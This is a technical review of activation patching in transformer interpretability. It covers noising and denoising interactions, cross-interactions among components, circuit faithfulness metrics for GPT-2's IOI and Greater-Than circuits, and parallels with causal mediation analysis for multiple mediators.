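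Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that the two rankings agree more when the two prompts are closer in meaning. The number of altered words is a poor guide, since Greater-Than changes only two digits and gender bias only one word, yet both score far below IOI with swapped names. A better predictor may be whether the corrupted prompt still poses the same problem. After corruption, a singular subject still needs a matching verb, and an IOI sentence with swapped names still has a repeated name to discard. But nearly every two-digit ending is valid when the start year is 1701, and a pABC sentence has no repeated name. Five pairings are too few to show which description is right, and the formula uses distances between activations, which need not match either description.

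The high correlations in the top two rows may also be a result of averaging. If a dataset contains both orders of each pair equally often, the interactions of the swapped pairs cancel in the average, and singular and plural sentences can be swapped in this way. The correlations of 0.996 and 0.919 compare averages, so they could be high even if many individual pairs had sizeable interactions. To rule this out, a researcher would need to look at the size of INT on each pair before averaging.

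The low values need caution too. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, and if most of them barely affect the answer, their order in either list means little. A correlation of 0.10 could therefore overstate the disagreement about the heads a researcher would study. But the rankings also differ for important heads. In GPT-2 small with pABC prompts, the name mover L9H9 ranks first of 144 heads by denoising and twelfth by noising.

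### Moving one activation gradually

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also tested the effect of distance directly, using six heads with different roles in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit. They moved each head's activation gradually along a straight line from its clean value to its corrupted value and computed the mean INT at each point. The size of the interaction grew approximately in proportion to the distance, with INT becoming more negative for L9H9 and more positive for the S-inhibition head L8H6.

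The experiment changes the component's distance but not the bypass's. In the Y = z² example, going halfway would halve u and so halve the interaction, from 12 to 6. Any smooth function produces a straight line over a short enough distance, but here the line stayed roughly straight all the way to the corrupted value, which means that the average curvature changed little along the way. If curvature had varied a lot, the interaction could have risen and then fallen, or changed sign.

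If the prompts themselves became more similar, the bypass's change would shrink as well, and the formula predicts that INT would fall faster, roughly with the square of the distance between the prompts. The result does not test this prediction, and a researcher could not test it as precisely, because there is no sentence halfway between "John gave a drink to" and "Mary gave a drink to".

### Why early work found so little interaction

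Vig and colleagues found the near-absence of interaction among attention heads surprising for such a nonlinear model. They checked it by measuring each head's indirect effect in both directions on every Winobias example, where the two prompts differ only in "she" or "he". A line fitted to all the heads and examples had a slope of 1.04 and an intercept of 0.00, so the effects in the two directions agreed very well on average. The fit explained 78% of the variation, so the effects could still differ substantially on individual examples.

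Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute this result to the prompts. Swapping one pronoun changes the component and its bypass only slightly, so the upper limit on INT is low. The effect sizes support this explanation. In GPT-2 small, the swap changed the ratio between the two candidate endings by only about 25% on average. Vig and colleagues also patched only the attention weights from the final pronoun to the earlier words. This changes how much a head draws from each earlier word but not the information available there, which further limits the component's change.

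A one-word change in the same paper had a very different outcome. When Vig and colleagues replaced professions such as "nurse" with "man" or "woman", the effects of GPT-2 small's neurons, measured one at a time, summed to 4.0. Patching all the neurons together had an effect of 112.3. They concluded that the neurons work synergistically.

Some of that gap comes from the outcome measure. Vig and colleagues scored the proportional change in the ratio between two words' probabilities, and the logit difference is the logarithm of that ratio. Suppose two neurons each add 1 to the logit difference regardless of the other. Each multiplies the ratio by 2.72 and so scores 1.72 alone, for a sum of 3.44, but together they score 6.39. They look synergistic when measured by the ratio, although they do not interact in logits. The two measures nearly agree when the change is 25%, but not when it is hundredfold.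 The 112.3 is therefore weak evidence of interaction inside the network. The correlation of 0.603 for gender bias is a better reason to doubt that one-word changes are always safe.

### Compiled models and the benchmarks built on them

Researchers who want to test a patching method need a network whose circuit they already know. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár et al., 2023) presents a compiler that produces such networks by turning a short human-written program into transformer weights, without training. The compiler gives each variable in the program its own set of directions in the residual stream, at right angles to those of every other variable. Each attention head or MLP reads only the variables that its step of the program uses. The compiled models also have no layer normalisation, which in an ordinary transformer rescales the whole stream, so that each component's output affects how later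 layers read the output of every other component.

One of the example programs computes what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter "x". An MLP marks each "x" with a 1 and every other letter with a 0, and an attention head then averages the marks. Patching all the MLP's marks changes everything the head averages. The letters still travel along the bypass, but no later step uses them to compute the answer. Noising and denoising the MLP therefore both give the total effect, and INT is zero.

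Vaidyanathan and colleagues looked for interactions in 129 compiled programs from the repository of InterpBench, a benchmark for circuit-finding methods. In 99 of them, INT was below 0.00001 in magnitude for every component and every pair of inputs. An interaction requires a step, such as comparing two counts, that uses the patched component's output together with something else that the change of input affects. Even in the other 30 programs, INT was zero for nearly half of the combinations of component and input pair in which patching affected the output.

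Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that compiled models are unrealistic because most of their weights and activations are zero. They instead trained 86 new transformers as test subjects, 85 of them to follow the circuits of compiled programs. During training, they patched matching components in the program and the transformer and penalised any difference in the outputs. They also penalised the transformer if patching a component outside the circuit changed its answer. The resulting weights look much more like those of an ordinarily trained network.

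Vaidyanathan and colleagues' count applies only to the compiled programs, but the training procedure gives a reason to expect little interaction in these trained models too. INT depends only on the outputs of a clean run, a corrupted run and two patched runs, and Gupta and colleagues trained the transformers to reproduce the program's output in such runs. If the program's outputs show no interaction, a transformer that reproduces them won't show any either. The match is looser for tasks whose answers are categories, because the transformer only has to choose the same category and its logits may still show interaction.

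The remaining InterpBench model performs a simplified version of IOI with three steps: duplicate-token, S-inhibition and name-moving. It lacks the backup and negative name movers, the parallel heads that make the GPT-2 circuit hard to score.

Gupta and colleagues describe their benchmark as a worst-case test, meaning that a method that fails on these small models will not give faithful results on large ones. That argument is sound for failures, but a success is less informative, because a method that cannot handle interactions could still score well on circuits that contain hardly any. On 16 of the models, for instance, a search that patches connections one by one clearly beat a method that learns which components to keep. This ranking may not hold in a model like GPT-2 medium, where noising and denoising barely agree. Reporting scores separately for the programs that have interactions would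 make the benchmark more useful here.

### The dilemma in choosing prompts

If similar prompts keep the interaction small, that is one reason to use them. *how to think about activation patching*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, gives another. An IOI sentence activates many circuits at once, including ones that register that the sentence is in its second clause and that the next word should be a name. Most of these behave the same way whichever name is repeated, so patching between prompts with the names swapped singles out the parts that track the names.

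But patching between similar prompts cannot reveal the role of a component whose activation is the same on both. Under the AND rule, suppose the corrupted prompt switches off M but not N. Noising M takes the output from 1 to 0, and denoising M takes it from 0 to 1. Both effects are 1, so the interaction is zero. N has no effect in either direction because its activation never changes. A researcher would reasonably report that M produces the behaviour by itself, although the behaviour also requires N. An interaction of zero on one pair of prompts therefore does not show that a component works independently.

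Similarly, in the IOI circuit, Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that swapping names would have hidden the induction heads, and that pABC prompts reveal them because the heads contribute almost entirely through interaction on those prompts. But a swap may not hide them completely, because it still changes the position they signal.

The pABC prompts expose more of the circuit, but each head's score then depends heavily on the direction of patching. A researcher who uses only swapped prompts gets stable scores but learns only which heads carry the difference between the two names.

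Using both kinds of prompt takes little compute in a model of this size, and it separates two situations that look identical in a single sweep. A head that scores near zero with swapped names but has a large noising effect with pABC prompts probably supplies something that both swapped sentences share. A head that scores near zero with both kinds of prompt, in both directions, is more likely to be irrelevant, though another head may still be compensating for it. For each pair, the four runs give INT exactly, whereas the upper limit requires the largest curvature over a whole region of activations. So a researcher who wants to ignore the interaction can measure it, and should compare its typical size on individual pairs with the reported effect.

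## What changes when several components are patched together?

Circuit researchers usually score heads one at a time, use the scores to choose a set, and then ablate the whole set, or everything outside it, to see how much of the behaviour depends on the set. The individual scores often fail to predict the result. In GPT-2 small on the Greater-Than task, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating MLP1 alone lowered the logit difference by 0.374 and ablating MLP2 alone lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the two separate effects. This surplus is the cross-interaction, or xINT, of the two MLPs.

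### Two components, then three

Write E(A) for component A's noising effect, and E(A, B) for the output lost when a researcher noises A and B in the same run. The cross-interaction is whatever the joint loss contains beyond the two single losses:

xINT(A, B) = E(A, B) − E(A) − E(B)

Rearranging the terms gives another way to read it:

xINT(A, B) = [E(A, B) − E(B)] − E(A)

The bracket is A's effect in a network without B. A positive xINT therefore means A matters more once B is gone, and a negative one means A matters less. The same holds with A and B swapped.

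Every run used to measure xINT starts from the clean prompt, so researchers can use mean or zero ablation, neither of which works for INT. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used mean ablation for the MLPs, averaging over prompts whose start year ends in 01. They found the same pattern when they patched in activations from each prompt's corrupted partner.

With three components, there are three single effects and three pairwise cross-interactions, and together they may still not add up to the joint effect. The remainder is the three-way term:

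xINT(A, B, C) = E(A, B, C) − E(A, B) − E(A, C) − E(B, C) + E(A) + E(B) + E(C)

The alternating signs follow the inclusion-exclusion rule for counting overlapping sets. Each component belongs to two of the three pairs, so subtracting the pairs removes its single effect twice, and the last three terms add it back once. The three-way term is also the amount by which xINT(A, B) changes when C is already noised.

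Theorem 4.1 of Vaidyanathan and colleagues extends this to any set S of components:

E(S) = Σ E(M) + Σ xINT(T)

The first sum runs over the single components M in S, and the second over every subset T with at least two members. Each cross-interaction is an alternating sum over the non-empty subsets R of T:

xINT(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |R|) E(R)

The theorem follows from substituting the second formula into the first and counting how often each E(R) appears with a plus or minus sign. If S contains any components that R lacks, half of the subsets of those components have an even number of members and half have an odd number, so the signs cancel. Only E(S) remains, because there are no components left to add when R equals S. The proof uses no property of transformers, so the theorem holds for any network, but the size of each term has to be measured.

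The number of terms grows exponentially with the number of components. A set of n components has n single effects and 2ⁿ − n − 1 cross-interactions. That makes 4 cross-interactions for three components, 1,013 for ten and 67,108,837 for the 26 heads of the IOI circuit. A researcher could measure all 10,296 pairs of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, but not all of their roughly 2 × 10⁴³ cross-interactions.

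Testing pairs of components is not always sufficient either. Suppose that any one of three heads is enough to produce the output. Noising one or two of them has no effect, but noising all three removes the output. All the single effects and pairwise cross-interactions are then zero, and the three-way term accounts for the whole effect.

### Why the signs of INT and xINT are opposite

Suppose that A and B work side by side, with neither reading the other's output, and that together they carry everything from input to output. B is then the whole of A's bypass. Noising B in a clean run leaves A clean and everything else corrupted, which is the same as denoising A in a corrupted run. Noising both reproduces the corrupted run. With TE, NIE and PIE for the total, noising and denoising effects, this means

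E(A, B) = TE

E(B) = TE − PIE(A)

and so

xINT(A, B) = TE − NIE(A) − [TE − PIE(A)] = −INT(A)

The table applies this to the four rules from earlier, in which each component outputs 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The last row instead shows a chain in which B copies A and the output copies B.

| Arrangement | E(A) | E(B) | E(A, B) | xINT(A, B) | INT(A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
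| AND | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | +1 |
| OR | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 | −1 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Exclusive-or | −1 | −1 | 0 | +2 | −2 |
| Chain | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Two redundant components, as in the OR row, have a negative INT and a positive xINT for the same reason. A adds little while B is working, so A's noising effect is smaller than its denoising effect and increases once B is gone. A reader who associates redundancy with negative interaction will misread a table of xINT values.

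The exact reversal holds only when the two components make up the whole route. A head in a real network interacts with many other components, and its INT reflects all of these interactions at once, so a negative INT does not guarantee a positive xINT with any particular head.

### A chain looks like an AND

In the chain, noising A switches off B and therefore the output, which falls by 1. Noising B alone also lowers the output by 1. Noising both still lowers it by only 1, because noising either one is enough to switch it off. So xINT is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, the same as for AND.

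Yet the chain is linear, and INT is zero for both components, since denoising either one restores the output completely. The cross-interaction is negative because adding the two single scores counts the same signal twice. If A also sends 2 units straight to the output, then noising A lowers the output by 3, noising B lowers it by 1, and noising both lowers it by 3. The xINT is still −1, and its magnitude is the size of the signal that passes through both components.

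xINT alone therefore cannot tell a chain from an AND. INT separates them in this tiny network, where it is 0 for the chain and +1 for the AND. In a transformer, INT may come from other partners, so path patching is a better test. A researcher can change A only in the input to the final step and leave B at its clean value. That costs nothing in the chain and everything in the AND.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues found negative cross-interactions between the S-inhibition heads and the heads that feed them, and interpreted these as a serial dependency of the kind Heimersheim and Nanda call AND. That interpretation is reasonable, but a simple linear relay would also produce negative interactions.

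### The early MLPs of the Greater-Than circuit

A positive xINT is harder to explain by double counting, so the result for MLP1 and MLP2 is more informative. Hanna, Liu and Variengien, who first mapped the Greater-Than circuit, described its early MLPs as a chain in which each depends on those before it, except that MLP2 does not depend on MLP1. If that description were complete, the linked pairs should have negative cross-interactions. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured all six pairs on 1,000 prompts, using the mean logit of the valid year endings minus the mean logit of the invalid ones.

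| Pair | xINT, mean ablation | xINT, resample ablation |
|---|---|---|
| MLP0 and MLP1 | −0.286 | −0.282 |
| MLP0 and MLP2 | −0.391 | −0.429 |
| MLP0 and MLP3 | −0.361 | −0.394 |
| MLP1 and MLP3 | −0.039 | −0.057 |
| MLP1 and MLP2 | +0.216 | +0.194 |
| MLP2 and MLP3 | +0.134 | +0.087 |

The first four pairs fit the chain, but MLP2 does not, because it matters more when either MLP1 or MLP3 is lost. Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that MLP2 partly compensates for both. The overlap between MLP2 and MLP3 may be larger than the measured 0.134, because MLP3 also reads from MLP2. That link on its own would make xINT negative, and the measured value combines both effects.

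Nobody had ablated these MLPs in combination before, so this result can't be checked against an independent one. But the sign stays the same when the ablation method changes, and anyone who ranked the MLPs one at a time would have underestimated how much MLP1 and MLP2 matter together.

### Removing the circuit does more damage than removing every head

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also treated the IOI circuit as one component and the remaining heads as another. On 1,000 prompt pairs, they replaced the heads' outputs at every position with those from the paired pABC prompt.

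| Heads ablated | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 26 circuit heads | 4.75 |
| The other 118 heads | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

Ablating every head did less damage than ablating the circuit alone. This held for 860 of the 1,000 individual pairs, so a few unusual prompts do not explain the result. The cross-interaction between the circuit and the other heads is −2.52.

The figure of 3.68 is the total effect of changing the prompt. Attention heads are the only parts of a transformer that move information between positions, and the two prompts in a pair end with the same word, so patching all 144 heads makes the computation at the final position the same as in the corrupted run. Ablating the circuit alone has an effect about 1.07 larger, and the model then favours the wrong name more than it does on a prompt that mentions neither name.

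Ablating the other 118 heads therefore lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit has already been ablated. The negative name movers cannot cause this increase, because they belong to the circuit and are already ablated. One possible reason is that the clean prompt contains "John" twice and "Mary" once, so heads that copy names indiscriminately would favour "John" when nothing steers them away from it.

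The value of −2.52 is also a sum of the cross-interactions of every set that includes at least one head from each group, so large terms of opposite sign could be cancelling out.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) had already noticed this pattern in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, where they cut individual connections instead of whole heads. When they patched in activations from a corrupted prompt, cutting every connection in GPT-2 small did less harm than cutting only the circuit's connections, for both IOI and Greater-Than. This did not happen when they used zeros. They concluded that the damage from a knockout is not enough to judge a circuit, because it is sensitive to artefacts of the dataset.

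For the IOI heads, based on the figure of 1.44, the heads outside the circuit help when the circuit is present. This rules out a simpler explanation for their result, which would need no interaction, that the rest of the model works against the right answer.

### Faithfulness is a joint patching effect

A circuit's faithfulness is how much of the behaviour survives when a researcher ablates everything outside it, as Wang and colleagues did for IOI. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that the amount lost is a joint noising effect:

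F = E(all components outside the circuit)

F is zero when the circuit matches the model, and it is 1.44 for the IOI heads in their experiment. Many papers instead report the surviving fraction, which Wang and colleagues give as 87%.

Theorem 4.1 therefore applies to F, so F is the sum of the single effects of the 118 outside heads and about 3 × 10³⁵ cross-interactions. The usual head-by-head ranking measures none of these interactions, so a circuit made from the top-ranked heads can be unfaithful even if every score in the ranking is correct. F can also be close to zero because helpful and harmful heads outside the circuit cancel out, so a value near zero does not show that the outside heads are irrelevant.

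A good score also doesn't identify a unique circuit. In the OR example, keeping A, keeping B or keeping both preserves the output perfectly, so all three circuits get the top score. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found the same problem in a network trained to compute exclusive-or, with two hidden layers of three neurons each. When they tested its possible subnetworks, 85 computed the function perfectly. A language model is far larger, so it has much more room for such duplication.

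Some studies run the test in the other direction, restoring the circuit's clean activations in a corrupted run. This version is easier to pass, because a late head's clean activations contain information from earlier heads outside the circuit.

#### How far the scores move

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared the patching methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. They then retested the IOI circuit, varying whether they ablated heads or connections, whether they patched in means or activations from another prompt, and whether they kept to the circuit's token positions. Depending on the combination, the circuit's faithfulness score, originally 87%, could rise above 100% or fall below 0%.

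Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections at particular positions. Ablating the connections outside it, with positions treated separately, gave a median score well above 100%, so F was negative and those connections were on balance working against the right answer. Patching in activations from another prompt instead of means gave lower scores, as did ablating at every position instead of particular ones.

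A circuit's score also depends on how results are averaged across prompts. Wang and colleagues divided the circuit's average logit difference by the model's average. If the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1, dividing the averages gives 89%, but taking the percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives 138%. Miller and colleagues found that the second method gave substantially higher scores on the real data. The percentages for individual prompts varied widely, with the middle half spanning up to 50 percentage points and a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent.

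They argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Their clearest example is the compiled Tracr program that computes the fraction of tokens equal to "x". An attention head in this program uses one of its input connections only to get the tokens' positions. These positions are the same for every input, so patching the connection from another input changes nothing, whereas setting it to zero destroys the information. The connection is therefore part of the circuit under zero ablation but not under patching from another input.

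Shi and colleagues removed connections from published circuits one after another, starting with those that seemed to matter least. They could remove about half of the Greater-Than circuit's connections, and about a fifth of the IOI circuit's, with little change in faithfulness. The IOI circuit's faithfulness sometimes rose and sometimes fell as they removed more connections.

They also tested whether each of six circuits performed as well as its model, contained all the relevant information and had no unnecessary connections. Two circuits from compiled Tracr models passed all three tests, while the IOI and Greater-Than circuits failed all three. This fits the near-absence of interactions in compiled models, though the Tracr circuits are also correct by construction.

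#### How much of this comes from interactions?

Vaidyanathan and colleagues present interaction as a unifying explanation for problems like these. The knockout numbers cannot be explained without it, but the other findings are weaker evidence. A network with additive effects could still give different scores for mean and resample ablation, because the two methods replace an activation with different values. Faithfulness could also rise and fall without interaction, because removing a harmful component raises the logit difference on its own. Shi and colleagues themselves point to such components, the negative name movers.

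Variation between prompts also has more than one source. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, computed exact patching scores for every connection in GPT-2 small, one prompt at a time. The standard deviation of a connection's score was often close to half its mean. Some of this variation is unavoidable if a connection's effect depends on the state of the rest of the network and that state differs for every prompt. But the connection's own activation also differs between prompts. Vaidyanathan and colleagues report that for 22 of the 26 IOI heads, the denoising effect, which does not contain INT, has a standard deviation larger than the absolute value of its mean.

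The variation carries over to the circuits, whatever its source. Méloux and colleagues resampled their datasets 100 times and searched for a circuit each time, using fast approximations to patching on three tasks and three models. The overlap between circuits averaged 0.561 on the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number found in at least one of them. On average, the circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 44% of inputs.

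Changing the settings of the search could have an even larger effect. In an instruction-tuned Llama model with about a billion parameters, one Greater-Than circuit overlapped with the reference circuit by only 0.086, but their error rates were almost the same (0.20 and 0.19). Redundancy would produce this pattern, as in the OR example, but so would noise in the approximations. Méloux and colleagues say that instability does not prove that several circuits are equally valid.

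To separate interaction from the other causes, a researcher would need to compare F with the sum of the outside components' single effects under each ablation method. If the sum changed as much as F did between methods, the choice of replacement value would be enough to explain the instability, but if only F changed, the cross-interactions would be responsible.

### What one score per pair leaves out

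With so many possible terms, researchers are tempted to measure only pairs and label each pair by its sign. In research on explaining AI predictions, a positive score usually means synergy (the two parts work only together) and a negative one means redundancy (either can replace the other). Researchers generally compute those scores by starting from a fully masked input and adding features back. This resembles denoising, so the signs have the same meaning for INT and the opposite meaning for xINT.

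Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, argue that one signed number per pair cannot capture how components interact. Their proof uses three random bits and an output that is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. The expected output stays at 1/2 until all three bits are known. Scores that credit each effect to the exact set that produces it give every pair zero. Scores that spread larger effects over pairs average a pair's joint effect when the third bit is unknown, which is 0, with its joint effect when that bit is known, which is +1/2 or −1/2, so the pair gets +1/4 or −1/4. Neither kind of score shows that the bits affect the expected output only as a set of three.

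Aghilar and colleagues say that this is an exact result about one kind of system, not a general impossibility theorem. It also depends on averaging over random values for the unknown bits. With a fixed prompt pair in which all three bits go from 1 to 0, noising one bit causes a drop of 1, noising two causes no drop, and noising all three causes a drop of 1, so each pair has an xINT of −2. Paired prompts would reveal the interaction, although the pairwise scores would still not capture the three-way term of +4.

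A majority vote among three components shows the more general problem. If the third component is on, either of the other two is enough for a majority, so they behave like an OR. If the third is off, both are needed, so they behave like an AND. Averaging the pair's interaction over the third component's two states gives zero, the same as for two components whose effects add. Aghilar and colleagues would instead record two numbers for the pair, the strongest synergy and the strongest redundancy in any state of the other components. Both numbers are 1 for the majority vote and 0 for the additive pair.

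They applied this to ten heads of the IOI circuit, measuring the logit difference for all 1,024 combinations of ablated and intact heads.

| Heads | Mean synergy | Mean redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| Induction with S-inhibition | 0.383 | 0.003 |
| Induction with previous-token | 0.282 | 0.000 |
| Name movers with each other | 0.272 | 0.165 |
| Duplicate-token with S-inhibition | 0.266 | 0.000 |
| S-inhibition with each other | 0.200 | 0.039 |
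| Duplicate-token with induction | 0.000 | 0.226 |

The bottom row makes sense, since duplicate-token and induction heads supply the same signal by different routes. Aghilar and colleagues describe pairs with the same role as mainly redundant, but their own results show more synergy than redundancy for both the name movers and the S-inhibition heads. Taking the strongest value can also mislead, because the other eight heads have 256 possible states for each pair, and a large score may come from a single combination of ablations that never resembles the model's normal operation.

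In *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components*, Jansma (2025) divides the joint effect of several variables into a separate part for each way they can share it. For an OR gate whose inputs are each on with probability p, the redundant part is 1 − p and the synergistic part is p. When the inputs are usually off, switching on either one changes the output. When they are usually on, changing the output requires switching off both. So the same gate counts as redundant or synergistic depending on its starting state, just as noising and denoising give different results for a pair of backup heads.

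The method can report redundancy and synergy between components whose effects just add. Jansma defines the redundant part of two variables' effects as the smaller of their single effects, so two components that each add 1 to the output, with no overlap, would score 1 for redundancy and 1 for synergy. Jansma acknowledges that the definition is simple and that others are possible. The number of parts is a harder problem to overcome, because it grows from 4 for two variables to 18 for three and 166 for four. Jansma puts the practical limit at about five variables.

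## How do statisticians treat several mediators, and what carries over to networks?

Epidemiologists also have to divide one effect among mediators that influence each other. Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues (2014), in *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*, asked how heavy drinking raises systolic blood pressure. Drinking could act through body mass index (BMI) or through GGT, a liver enzyme, but BMI also affects GGT. Adding the whole effect through BMI to the whole effect through GGT therefore double-counts the route that passes through both.

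The separate effects of two mediators may not sum to their joint effect even when neither mediator affects the other, as with M and N under the AND rule. The sum is guaranteed to equal the joint effect only if the mediators neither influence each other nor interact.

Loh, Moerkerke and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling indirect effects through multiple mediators*, describe three rules from the older literature for dividing an indirect effect among mediators. The strictest counts only the path that passes through a given mediator and no other, so it omits every path through several mediators. A looser rule counts all the paths through the mediator, and the separate effects can then add up to more than the joint effect. A compromise excludes paths that reach the mediator through earlier ones. Under this rule, the separate effects add up to the joint effect, but only if no mediator changes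 the effect of another. An ordinary noising patch follows the looser rule, since it disturbs every path through the component.

### Four paths through two mediators

Suppose M1 affects M2. A change of prompt can then reach the output by four paths:

- directly, around both mediators
- through M1 alone
- through M2 alone
- through M1 and then M2

A single expression covers every combination of clean and corrupted paths:

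Y(x, M1(x′), M2(x″, M1(x‴)))

Each of the four x's controls one path, in the order listed, and is 1 for clean or 0 for corrupted.

In a made-up network, the prompt supplies a signal of 1 when clean and 0 when corrupted. M1 copies this signal. M2 outputs 1 only if both the prompt's signal and M1's output are 1. The final output is the prompt's signal plus M1 plus twice M2, so the total effect is 4.

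| Path | Effect with the other paths corrupted | Effect with the other paths clean |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | 1 |
| M1 alone | 1 | 1 |
| M2 alone | 0 | 2 |
| M1, then M2 | 0 | 2 |
| Sum | 2 | 6 |

The first two paths each contribute 1 in any state of the network. The 2 units from M2 require both of its inputs, so each of the last two paths contributes 2 if the other is clean and 0 if the other is corrupted. Because of this dependence, neither column adds up to 4.

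An analyst can get path effects that sum to the total effect by switching the paths from corrupted to clean one at a time and crediting each path with the change that follows. Four paths can be switched in 24 orders. Each path effect has eight versions, one for every state of the other three paths, so there are 4,096 ways to pick one version of each effect. Daniel and colleagues proved that only the 24 combinations given by these orders always sum to the total effect. In the made-up network, 12 of the orders credit M2's 2 units to the path through M2 alone, and the other 12 credit them to the path through M1 and then M2.

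With n mediators in a sequence, each affecting all later ones, there are 2ⁿ paths and (2ⁿ)! decompositions. Three mediators already have 40,320.

One way to avoid choosing is to average over all the orders. Daniel and colleagues define an average that gives a weight of 1/4 to each of the two versions in the table and 1/12 to each of the six in between. The averages add up to the total effect, but an average can be a value that the effect never takes. In the made-up network, each path into M2 has an average effect of 1, although its effect is always 0 or 2. Daniel and colleagues know of no intuitive interpretation for these averages with two or more mediators, and they recommend reporting how much the versions vary.

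For the drinking data, all 24 decompositions gave similar results because there was little sign of interaction. Heavy drinking raised blood pressure by an estimated 7.63 mmHg in total. The effect through GGT alone was between 2.85 and 3.10 mmHg in all eight versions, and the direct effect was between 5.07 and 5.25 mmHg. The estimates were imprecise, however, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.89 to 11.37 mmHg for the total effect.

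### The recanting witness and the cross-world assumption

A path-specific effect is the change in the outcome when the treatment changes along chosen paths and stays fixed along all others. Chen Avin, Ilya Shpitser and Judea Pearl showed in 2005 that some of these effects cannot be worked out even from experimental data.

The obstacle to isolating the effect along one path is a variable that lies on both that path and an excluded one. Such a variable is called a recanting witness because it would need a different value on each path, like a witness who changes their story. To isolate the path from drinking through BMI alone, an analyst would need to know what a man's blood pressure would be if his BMI were that of a heavy drinker but his GGT responded to the BMI he would have had as a lighter drinker. The analyst can't observe this because no man has both BMIs at once.

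Daniel and colleagues could identify only eight of the 32 path effects for two linked mediators without extra assumptions about M1's two values. An effect is identified if perfect data of the available kind would determine it. The eight are versions of the direct effect and the effect through M2 alone in which M1 keeps one value throughout. No version of the other two effects can be identified without those assumptions, and every complete decomposition needs a version of both.

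To estimate the rest, they had to assume how strongly a man's BMI if he drank heavily correlates with his BMI if he did not. The data contain no information about this correlation, so they tried values from 0 to 1 and found that their results barely changed.

A similar difficulty affects studies with one mediator. Vansteelandt and Daniel (2017), in *Interventional effects for mediation analysis with multiple mediators*, state the usual solution, the cross-world assumption:

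Y(a, m) is independent of M(a′), given the background variables

Y(a, m) is a patient's outcome under treatment with the mediator set to m, and M(a′) is the same patient's mediator value without treatment. If the two are independent, an analyst can combine the average outcome of treated patients with the mediator values of untreated ones. Nobody can check this assumption, because that would require observing the same patient both with and without treatment. Ryan Andrews and Vanessa Didelez wrote a 2021 article about the assumption.

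### Four responses and what they give up

The simplest response is to treat both mediators as one block, as Tyler VanderWeele and Stijn Vansteelandt proposed. The analyst then measures the effect through at least one mediator and the effect that bypasses both. These effects are 3 and 1 in the made-up network. The order of the mediators no longer matters, but Vansteelandt and Daniel object that the result gives no insight into the separate pathways. A block can also interact with the paths that bypass it, so noising and denoising the block may still give different results.

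Sequential decompositions split an effect into the part through M1, the part through M2 but not M1, and the part through neither. They require the analyst to know which mediator comes first, and they can fail if the two mediators have a hidden common cause. Steen and colleagues developed a flexible version for longer sequences of mediators in 2017, but Gao and colleagues note that it has no separate terms for interaction.

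The same three labels can also refer to different quantities. Vansteelandt and Daniel describe a version of the sequential approach in which M2's own path becomes clean before the paths through M1. *Clarifying causal mediation analysis* describes a version in which the paths through M1 become clean first. In the made-up network, the first version assigns 3 units to M1 and 0 to M2, while the second assigns 1 to M1 and 2 to M2.

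Interventional effects replace each patient's own mediator value with a random draw from a distribution. To measure the effect through M1, Vansteelandt and Daniel keep the treatment on and draw M2 from its untreated distribution. They draw M1 independently of M2, and compare outcomes when M1 comes from its treated distribution with outcomes when it comes from its untreated one. This approach avoids the cross-world assumption, and the analyst doesn't need to know which mediator affects the other. *Interventional Approach for Path-Specific Effects* (Lin and VanderWeele, 2017) extends the idea to single paths.

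The drawback is that independent draws break the link between mediators. Vansteelandt and Daniel give the example of smoking in pregnancy, which raises the risk of asthma only in children with a particular genotype. If a programme reduced smoking only among mothers of children without that genotype, it would prevent no asthma through smoking. The interventional effect through smoking would still not be zero, because independent draws pair the reduced smoking with children of both genotypes. The separate effects therefore add up to the total effect only with an extra term for the treatment's effect on how the mediators vary together. Loh and colleagues stress that this term cannot be attributed to any single mediator.

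Interpretability researchers do something comparable when they patch in activations from random prompts instead of matched ones. Suppose two components always have the same value on clean prompts, +1 on half of them and −1 on the rest, and both are 0 on corrupted prompts. The output is their product, so it is 1 on every clean prompt. If a researcher draws the two activations from separate random clean prompts, they match only half the time, so the average output is 0. Both interventional indirect effects are then zero, and the leftover term contains the whole effect.

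Gao and colleagues instead give interactions their own terms. For two mediators they split the total effect into ten parts:

- one controlled direct effect
- three reference interactions
- four interactions that involve mediation
- two effects due to mediation alone

When M1 affects M2, the method avoids the recanting witness by giving M1 the same value wherever it appears in an expression. This keeps every term identifiable, but the method can no longer separate M1's own path to the outcome from its path through M2. It also requires a reference value for each mediator, and networks have no obvious one. The number of terms depends on how they are defined. A 2020 preprint by Gao and colleagues had nine terms for linked mediators, because two of the reference interactions could be identified only as a sum. The published version defines those two interactions differently and keeps them separate.

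The table shows how these methods divide the total effect of 4 in the made-up network.

| Method | Around both | M1 | M2 | Interaction or leftover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential, M2's own path clean first | 1 | 3 | 0 | none |
| Sequential, M1's paths clean first | 1 | 1 | 2 | none |
| Interventional | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Explicit interaction terms | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

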